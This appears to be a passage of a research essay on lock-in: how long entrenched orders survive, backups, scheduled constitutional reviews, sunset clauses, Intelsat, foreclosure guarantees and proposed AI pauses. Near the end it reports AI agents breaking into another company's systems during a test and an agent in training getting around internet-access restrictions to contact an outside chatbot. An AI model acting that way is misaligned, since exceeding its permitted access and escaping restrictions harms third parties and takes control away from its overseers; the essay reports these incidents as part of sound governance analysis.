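| Chance of failure | Survives 10,230 years | Survives 10.5 million years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every ten years | Less than 1 in 10⁴⁶ | Effectively 0 | 0 |
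| 10% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 35% | 12% | 0 |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much in each later one | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the second row, the rulers have a 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, chance of surviving ten periods. Their order still ends eventually, but it has a 4 per cent chance of outlasting the next ten billion years. In the third row, the chance of failure shrinks so fast that the order may never end. About nine-tenths of the total risk to the order comes in its first 70 years, so challengers have nearly all of their chance in that time.

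Permanence is possible only if the chances of failure in all future periods have a finite sum, so a falling hazard is not enough by itself. If the chance were 10 per cent in the first period, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum would grow without limit and the order would be certain to end. But it would still have about a two in three chance of surviving 30 doubling periods, or more than ten billion years, so the end could come far too late to help anyone.

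The same mechanism could serve better purposes. MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* that it might let short pauses for reflection extend themselves.

### Why an old order is not overdue

The hazard an observer should assign can fall even if nothing about the order changes, as Tarsney notes. Suppose an order is equally likely to be fragile, with a hazard of 1 in 100 per year, or sturdy, with a hazard of 1 in 100,000. The expected hazard at the start is about 1 in 200 per year. A fragile order would almost never last 1,000 years, so an order that survives that long is almost certainly sturdy. The expected hazard is then about 1 in 96,000 per year.

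Using the initial average throughout would imply a chance of less than 1 per cent that the order lasts 1,000 years, when the true figure is nearly 50 per cent. Long survival is therefore a reason to expect the order to last longer still.

As with long-ruling dictators, survival alone does not show whether an order has grown stronger or was strong from the start.

### From interruptions to usable windows

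Suppose a bad order suffers one interruption per 1,000 years on average, 20 per cent of interruptions are usable windows, and challengers use half of those for the better. The rate of improvement is

1/1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1/10,000 per year,

so the average wait is 10,000 years, or more than 300 generations. There is a 37 per cent chance that it takes longer than that, and a 5 per cent chance that it takes longer than 30,000 years.

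The two fractions are not far from those for human autocracies. About 13 per cent of regimes ended within a year of a leader's natural death, and somewhat more than half of the autocracies that ended were replaced by another autocracy. But if an AI-run order restored itself so quickly that only 0.2 per cent of its interruptions were usable, the average wait for a usable one would be a million years.

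The calculation also treats every interruption as a fresh chance, which favours the challengers. An incumbent that survives one will probably repair the weakness it exposed, and the challengers who came forward may be dead or in prison. If the chance of a change for the better is 10 per cent in the first interruption and halves after each failure, the chance that one ever succeeds is only about 19 per cent, and waiting for more interruptions adds little after the first few. The same arithmetic is behind the table's last row.

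### Good arrangements fall too

Time exposes good orders to interruptions as well. Let a be the rate at which good orders give way to bad ones, and b the rate at which bad orders give way to good ones. If both rates stay constant, the world eventually moves in each direction equally often, which means that

(share of time in good orders) × a = (share of time in bad orders) × b.

The long-run share of time in good orders is therefore b/(a + b). If b is 1 in 10,000 per year, as in the calculation above, the share depends on how long good orders last:

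- If they also last 10,000 years on average, the world spends half its time in them.
- If they fall a quarter as often, and so last 40,000 years, it spends 80 per cent.
- If they last only 1,000 years, it spends 9 per cent.

Making every order twice as hard to overturn would double the average length of each spell, good or bad, but leave these shares unchanged. The share of time spent under good orders rises only if good orders become harder to overturn relative to bad ones.

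The starting point matters for a while. If both rates are 1 in 10,000 per year, a world that starts with a good order has a 57 per cent chance of having a good order after 10,000 years, compared with 43 per cent for a world that starts with a bad one. The gap shrinks as e⁻ʳᵗ, where r is the sum of a and b, as in Tarsney's model. If openings were frequent, the effects of today's mistakes and achievements would therefore fade quickly and at the same rate.

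Tarsney raises a related worry that if a civilisation survives for a very long time but moves between good and bad conditions, its survival might have almost no expected value. He doubts this because the good and the bad would have to cancel almost exactly. In the 80 per cent case, they would cancel only if a year in a bad order were four times as bad as a year in a good order is good.

The two-state model assumes that neither kind of order can become permanent. If each new order had even a 5 per cent chance of becoming permanent, it is more likely than not that a permanent one would appear within 14 changes. Over very long periods, repeated openings would then replace one order with another until one lasted. This process would favour good orders only to the extent that they are more durable or win more often.

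### Backups and shared failures

Independent backups make total failure extremely rare. Suppose an order has three centres, any one of which can rebuild the others, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being out of action at any moment. If the failures are independent, all three are out of action together only one-millionth of the time. Faster repairs make this much rarer still. If the order can repair a centre in a month instead of a year, each centre is out of action for a twelfth as much of the time, and a triple failure is 1,728 (12³) times rarer.

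For the AI-run order with ten independent sites, the average wait for a week in which all ten fail is about 2 billion billion years. That is roughly 19,000 times longer than the time until the last stars burn out, which Tarsney takes to be about 100 trillion years. Such a week is therefore very unlikely to occur before then.

A software flaw that every centre shares would undo most of this protection. If such a flaw disabled all three centres at once for one ten-thousandth of the time, total failure would be about a hundred times as common as before, and the flaw would account for 99 per cent of it. Quick repairs would also stop helping if no working centre were left to make them.

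Distant settlements can still share some risks. Tarsney notes that settling space clearly protects a civilisation from asteroids and volcanic eruptions, but much less from engineered diseases, nuclear war or hostile AI. Distance would also give limited protection to an order that ran many planets with copies of one system, because every copy could have the same flaw.

Challengers also have to survive a shared failure and be ready to use it, so the rate of total failures is only an upper limit on the rate of usable windows that such failures create.

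### Which numbers are least certain?

Tarsney describes r as the most consequential number in his model and the hardest to estimate. In some ranges, dividing it by ten multiplies the value of reducing extinction risk by 10,000.

For usable windows, the trend in the hazard matters even more than its present level. If the interruption rate in the earlier example is wrong by a factor of ten, the average wait becomes 1,000 or 100,000 years instead of 10,000. But if challengers' chances halve after each failure, most bad orders never give way to better ones. We can learn little from history about which of these cases to expect, because recorded regimes lasted centuries at most and none had machines that could replace its police.

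The rate of shared failures is nearly as uncertain. Engineers can test one centre many times, but if an order has never lost all its centres at once, they have no record from which to estimate how often that happens. The order's rulers may also not know about a flaw that all the centres share.

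## Can chances to reopen a decision be built in from the start?

Relying on accidents makes little sense when usable windows may be thousands of years apart. Founders can instead fix dates on which people must decide again whether to keep an institution. Challengers then know when their chance will come and can prepare for it openly. This is authorised change rather than an interruption, because the old arrangement keeps working throughout. As a result, the incumbent is at full strength when the date arrives and has had just as long to prepare.

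### Jefferson's nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation may bind the next with its debts or laws. To calculate how long a generation lasts, he used a French mortality table and assumed the same number of births every year. He found that half of the people over 21 at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and law naturally expires after that time. With today's life expectancy in rich countries, the same method would give a term of more than 30 years.

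Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law would be equivalent to an expiry date only if the majority could always get its way, and that in practice factions, bribery and unequal representation prevent this. An expiry date shifts the need to act from the law's opponents to its supporters. If one chamber of a parliament wants to keep a law and the other wants to end it, the law then lapses instead of staying in force.

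In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison admired the idea but doubted that it would work. He thought a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and each revision might create factions that would not otherwise exist. If the deadline passed without agreement, the country might have no government at all. He also thought that many debts, such as those a country takes on to repel an invasion, benefit later generations. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, he argued, so property would lose value as each deadline approached.

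Madison also argued that the factions and bribery Jefferson saw as obstacles to repealing a bad law would make it equally hard to renew a good one. Expiry dates are therefore safer for rules that a society could do without for a while than for rules it depends on to function.

### How long constitutions last without a deadline

Many constitutions do not last long enough to reach Jefferson's deadline. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* estimates their average life at 17 years across all countries since 1789. Constitutions usually end through the kinds of upheaval that a scheduled review is meant to avoid.

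*The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, examines why some constitutions survive. According to the University of Illinois's Cline Center, only half of constitutions last more than 19 years, the same term Jefferson proposed.

Crises endanger constitutions, but according to *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, they last longer when many groups take part in adopting them, when the text is specific, and when people can amend it fairly easily. The U.S. Constitution is an exception because it has lasted more than two centuries despite being short and hard to amend.

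If easy amendment helps a constitution survive, building in regular chances to change part of an arrangement may protect the rest of it. That is welcome in a democracy, but a dictatorship that allowed small reforms every ten years might also last longer than one that allowed none.

### Asking voters every twenty years

The American states have the longest-running test of scheduled chances to reopen a decision. In 14 of them, the constitution requires officials to ask voters at fixed intervals whether to hold a convention, an elected assembly that can propose a new constitution or amendments to the old one. Ballotpedia's *Automatic ballot referral* lists intervals of 10 years in five states, 16 in Michigan and 20 in the other eight. If voters say yes, they later elect delegates and then vote on whatever the delegates propose.

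Voters used to approve constitutional conventions fairly often. Of the 19 votes between 1965 and 1984 in concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present*, seven led to a convention. The true number is probably eight, because the figures for Montana in 1970 seem to be reversed, and a convention met there the following year. None of the 36 votes between 1986 and 2022 led to a convention.

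Voters rejected a convention in two later votes. In Rhode Island in 2024, the margin was 62.4 to 37.6 per cent, according to the state's official results page, *2024 General Election* (2024). In Michigan on 3 November 2026, 24.4 per cent were in favour with 16 per cent of votes counted, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026). Support in Michigan had risen from 23 per cent in 1978 to 33 per cent in 2010, so if the early count holds, it has fallen back. The question will not return there until 2042, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *A Brief Michigan Constitutional History*.

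### Why voters now say no

Powerful groups oppose conventions. *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions* (Dinan, 2022) reports that legislators fear a convention will weaken the legislature, take over its agenda and turn delegates into rival candidates. *Periodic Constitutional Convention Referendums* (Snider, 2026) adds that business groups and unions have invested in their relationships with legislators and would have little influence over delegates who never stand for re-election. In Alaska in 2022, opponents outspent supporters by almost 80 to 1. In 2017, unions, environmental groups, Planned Parenthood and officials from both main parties urged New Yorkers to vote no, according to Newsday's *Constitutional convention voted down*. Only 17 per cent voted yes, the lowest share in the list.

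Voters mainly fear that a convention will take up unexpected subjects. Dinan (2025), in *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Constitutional Conventions*, finds little support for this fear in the record of 250 state conventions, because delegates know that voters can reject their work and often have. Rhode Island's 1986 convention, the last one to come from a scheduled vote, fits this account. According to Ballotpedia's *Rhode Island Question 1, Constitutional Convention Question (2024)*, its delegates considered 322 resolutions and put 14 questions to voters, who approved 11.

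That reassurance depends on voters having to ratify what a convention proposes. Between 1890 and 1902, five southern states held conventions largely to stop Black citizens from voting, and four of them put their new constitutions into force without a popular vote. All 14 states that schedule votes on whether to hold a convention now require voters to ratify the result.

But a run of no votes doesn't prove that scheduled openings have failed. Most of the conventions that came from scheduled votes met in New Hampshire, where even routine amendments to the constitution required a convention until 1964. Most Americans now have easier ways to make such changes. On the day Michigan turned down a convention, early counts showed 82 per cent support for a measure to restrict political donations from utilities and government contractors. Many voters apparently wanted a particular change and saw no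 need to reopen everything to get it.

The votes do show that scheduling a date doesn't by itself meet any of the three conditions for a usable window. It doesn't weaken defenders of the current arrangement or give challengers money or a plan.

Every seven years, Vermont instead convened a council of censors, which reviewed the constitution and could call a convention itself. Dinan counts ten conventions called this way between 1786 and 1870, before the state abolished the council. Pennsylvania had a similar council but soon dropped it. A small body with a duty to look for faults seems more likely to use a chance to reopen a decision than a whole electorate asked a vague question, though its members are also easier to pressure.

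### Laws with an expiry date

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, is closer to Jefferson's proposal. Legislators often renew these laws. Britain's income tax still expires every April, and Parliament has renewed it without a break since 1842. In 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 permanent in March 2006.

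Sunset clauses matter most when legislators are divided. Congress renewed the other two surveillance powers several times, but they lapsed in March 2020 when it failed to agree on another extension. The federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons also lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, although polls suggested that most Americans wanted to keep it. If legislators do not act, an expiry date helps those who want a law to end, here the opponents of surveillance and of gun control.

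Renewal can also involve a serious review. In Texas, most state agencies expire about every 12 years unless the legislature renews them, and a commission first examines whether each one is still useful. The legislature has kept most agencies but abolished a few dozen since 1977. A renewal vote without such a review can easily become a formality.

### Intelsat's temporary terms

Founders can also agree to temporary terms when they cannot yet agree on permanent ones. In 1964, the United States and ten other countries set up Intelsat to build and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Only the Americans had much of the technology, and their company, Comsat, began with about 61 per cent of the votes. The other members accepted this partly because the agreements were interim. The agreements required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, with the aim that these would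 take effect a year later.

The talks took longer than planned, and the permanent agreements did not take effect until February 1973. They capped any member's vote at 40 per cent and phased out Comsat's role as manager. By then Intelsat had dozens of members whose cooperation it needed, and some European governments were planning satellites of their own. The challengers had grown stronger during the delay, which seldom happens when the incumbent is hostile.

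In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. They consider it a useful alternative to the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, since countries will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Interim terms would let a few governments start quickly, without first settling who should control the technology permanently.

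The comparison between Intelsat and an AGI project is weakest on timing. Intelsat's interim agreements stayed in force until the members replaced them, so each year of delay preserved the American majority. That did the other members little harm, because a lead in satellites did not let Comsat take over its partners. A country with a majority in an AGI project might be far more powerful after a three-year delay and have no reason to give up its majority.

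### Closing some options to keep others open

The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, wanted to prevent another Enabling Act. A two-thirds majority in both houses can amend most of the Basic Law, and legislators have done so more than 60 times. But Article 79 forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy or the country's division into federal states, so no majority can lawfully vote to end elections.

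This rule also blocks some harmless changes. Germans could not amend the Basic Law to abolish their federal states and govern the country from the centre, even though France is governed that way and is a democracy. But under its last article, the Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Many of the drafters expected this to happen at reunification. In 1990, however, East Germany's new states joined under the existing text because that was faster, so the opportunity to adopt a new constitution went unused.

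In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls the general problem a lock-in paradox. A society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas, such as free speech, to stop any one set of values from taking over permanently. Finnveden and colleagues similarly write in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that some stability may be necessary to rule out bad lock-in for good, because without it repeated changes would sooner or later produce a permanent order.

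Their answer, an institution that is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, removes much of the paradox. A society can lock in the procedure for making decisions and leave the decisions open. But it still has to choose the procedure, and that choice favours some outcomes. If moral reflection is an endorsed source of change, for example, someone has to judge whether a new belief came from reflection or from propaganda. Finnveden and colleagues also warn that keeping such an institution stable might require some of the methods a ruler would use to lock in particular values.

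### Binding AI systems to a promise

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a case in which a country might want to close off one of its own options. Other governments may fear that advanced AI will soon let the United States threaten their survival, and some might attack first to prevent it. An ordinary promise of restraint would not reassure them much, because a country with overwhelming power would lose little by breaking its word, and the leaders who made the promise might no longer be in office.

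The two researchers therefore consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make the threatening act extremely difficult or impossible later. For instance, developers might build AI systems that refuse to help destroy another country's sovereignty, even if their own government orders it. Since AI systems already help to develop their successors, each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee.

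Patell and Guest consider this extremely hard to achieve. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. Rival governments would need to confirm that known systems carry the guarantee and that no secret ones exist. Even a system that worked as guaranteed might invent something for medicine or industry that an army could later use.

A self-perpetuating guarantee that worked would also be dangerous, because it would be designed to make a system's goals harder to change, and developers may need to change those goals if they turn out to be wrong. The same technique could preserve a foolish or malicious principle as easily as respect for sovereignty. A time limit might reduce this danger. Patell and Guest point out that other countries may need reassurance only until they catch up or gain some other advantage. But a country that expected to still be behind when the guarantee ended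 would have less reason to trust it.

### A pause that extends itself

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill proposes starting with a much smaller commitment. He imagines that the country leading in AI pauses frontier development for one month, just as AI begins to speed up its own progress. By the end of it, the country's leaders may realise they need more time and extend the pause by another month, then by several. One country could probably pause for a month without losing its lead, but hardly anyone would agree in advance to stop for decades. The leaders would also make each decision with better information, including advice from more advanced AI.

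He applies the same idea to constitutions. Representatives of every country could meet for a month to write rules for a world with AGI, including who owns resources in space. If a month proved too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again. This process, the benevolent counterpart of lock-in escape velocity, could end after a few months or continue for thousands of years, depending on how much reflection people needed.

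Under the proposal, the pause ends unless someone renews it. Jefferson wanted the same default for laws, but here it works against reflection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders have a 90 per cent chance of extending the pause at the end of each month. It would then last ten months on average and have a 31 per cent chance of reaching a full year. If the monthly chance were 50 per cent, it would last two months on average and have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a year.

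The probability of renewal would also change over time. It might rise as leaders discover how much they don't know, which MacAskill hopes will happen, or fall as rivals catch up. A country with a six-month lead cannot pause alone for a year and stay ahead, so a long pause would probably need other countries to join before the leader's advantage ran out.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has since paused some of its own work twice. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then stopped any internal work on its new model, Astra, that did not meet stricter controls. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for models close to release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September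 2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing Astra six days later.

Despite the stricter controls, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use that gave them access to tools. This time it set no date for resuming training and said it would do so only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause still appeared to be in force in early October.

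OpenAI went back to work after its short pause, then began a broader one with no fixed end after a new incident. This resembles MacAskill's process only superficially, because OpenAI did not decide at the end of August that it needed more time. At most, the sequence suggests that a company that has paused once may find it easier to pause again.

Company pauses are a weak test of the proposal for other reasons too. OpenAI's staff were trying to contain their agents, which is a narrower task than deciding how the world should govern AI. The company chose when to stop and could choose when to restart, and its competitors did not have to wait. Each week of delay also cost it money and may have lost it customers. A government could remove part of this competitive pressure by ordering every developer in its territory to stop, but it would still have to consider foreign rivals.

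### Who controls the schedule?

A review date only works if someone carries out the review, and that may be the incumbent's job. Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote every 20 years on whether to call a constitutional convention. concon.info reports that the legislature refused to hold the vote due in 1990. In 1994 voters rejected a proposal to drop the requirement, but the legislature still didn't hold the vote. Oklahomans last voted on the question in 1970.

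Officials can also hold the vote but then dispute how to count it. In Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, more people voted for a convention than against one, by 54 to 46 per cent in Maryland. In both states, the legislature argued that the constitution required a majority of everyone who took part in the election, which would make a blank answer count as a no. According to Snider, Maryland's legislature relied on the courts to treat the dispute as a political question and stay out of it.

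Even an unamendable rule depends on the people who enforce it. Honduras's constitution limited presidents to a single term and forbade any amendment to that limit. In 2015, the country's supreme court set the rule aside, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later.

Snider points out that conventions wrote the rule for a scheduled vote in 13 of the 14 states and citizens proposed it in the other, so none of the rules came from a legislature. This suggests that the best time to schedule the next opening is during the current one, before the winners have settled into office. Scheduling it then also gives challengers a way to make their own changes last without stopping later groups from reopening the matter.

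The penalty for skipping a review also matters. Oklahoma's legislators lost nothing when they ignored theirs. If the state's constitution had been set to lapse in 1990 unless voters renewed it, the legislators would have needed the vote to keep their jobs. But that rule would have risked the gap in government that Madison feared, so a milder penalty might be wiser, such as stopping legislators' pay until they hold the vote.

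An AI system might keep to a schedule more reliably than a legislature would. The methods that Finnveden and colleagues describe for preserving a goal over millions of years would work just as well if the goal were to hold a free vote every 20 years and obey the result. But the founders would have to specify who may vote, how to count a blank ballot, and what to do if a majority votes to abolish all later votes, and a mistake in those instructions could last as long as the system did.
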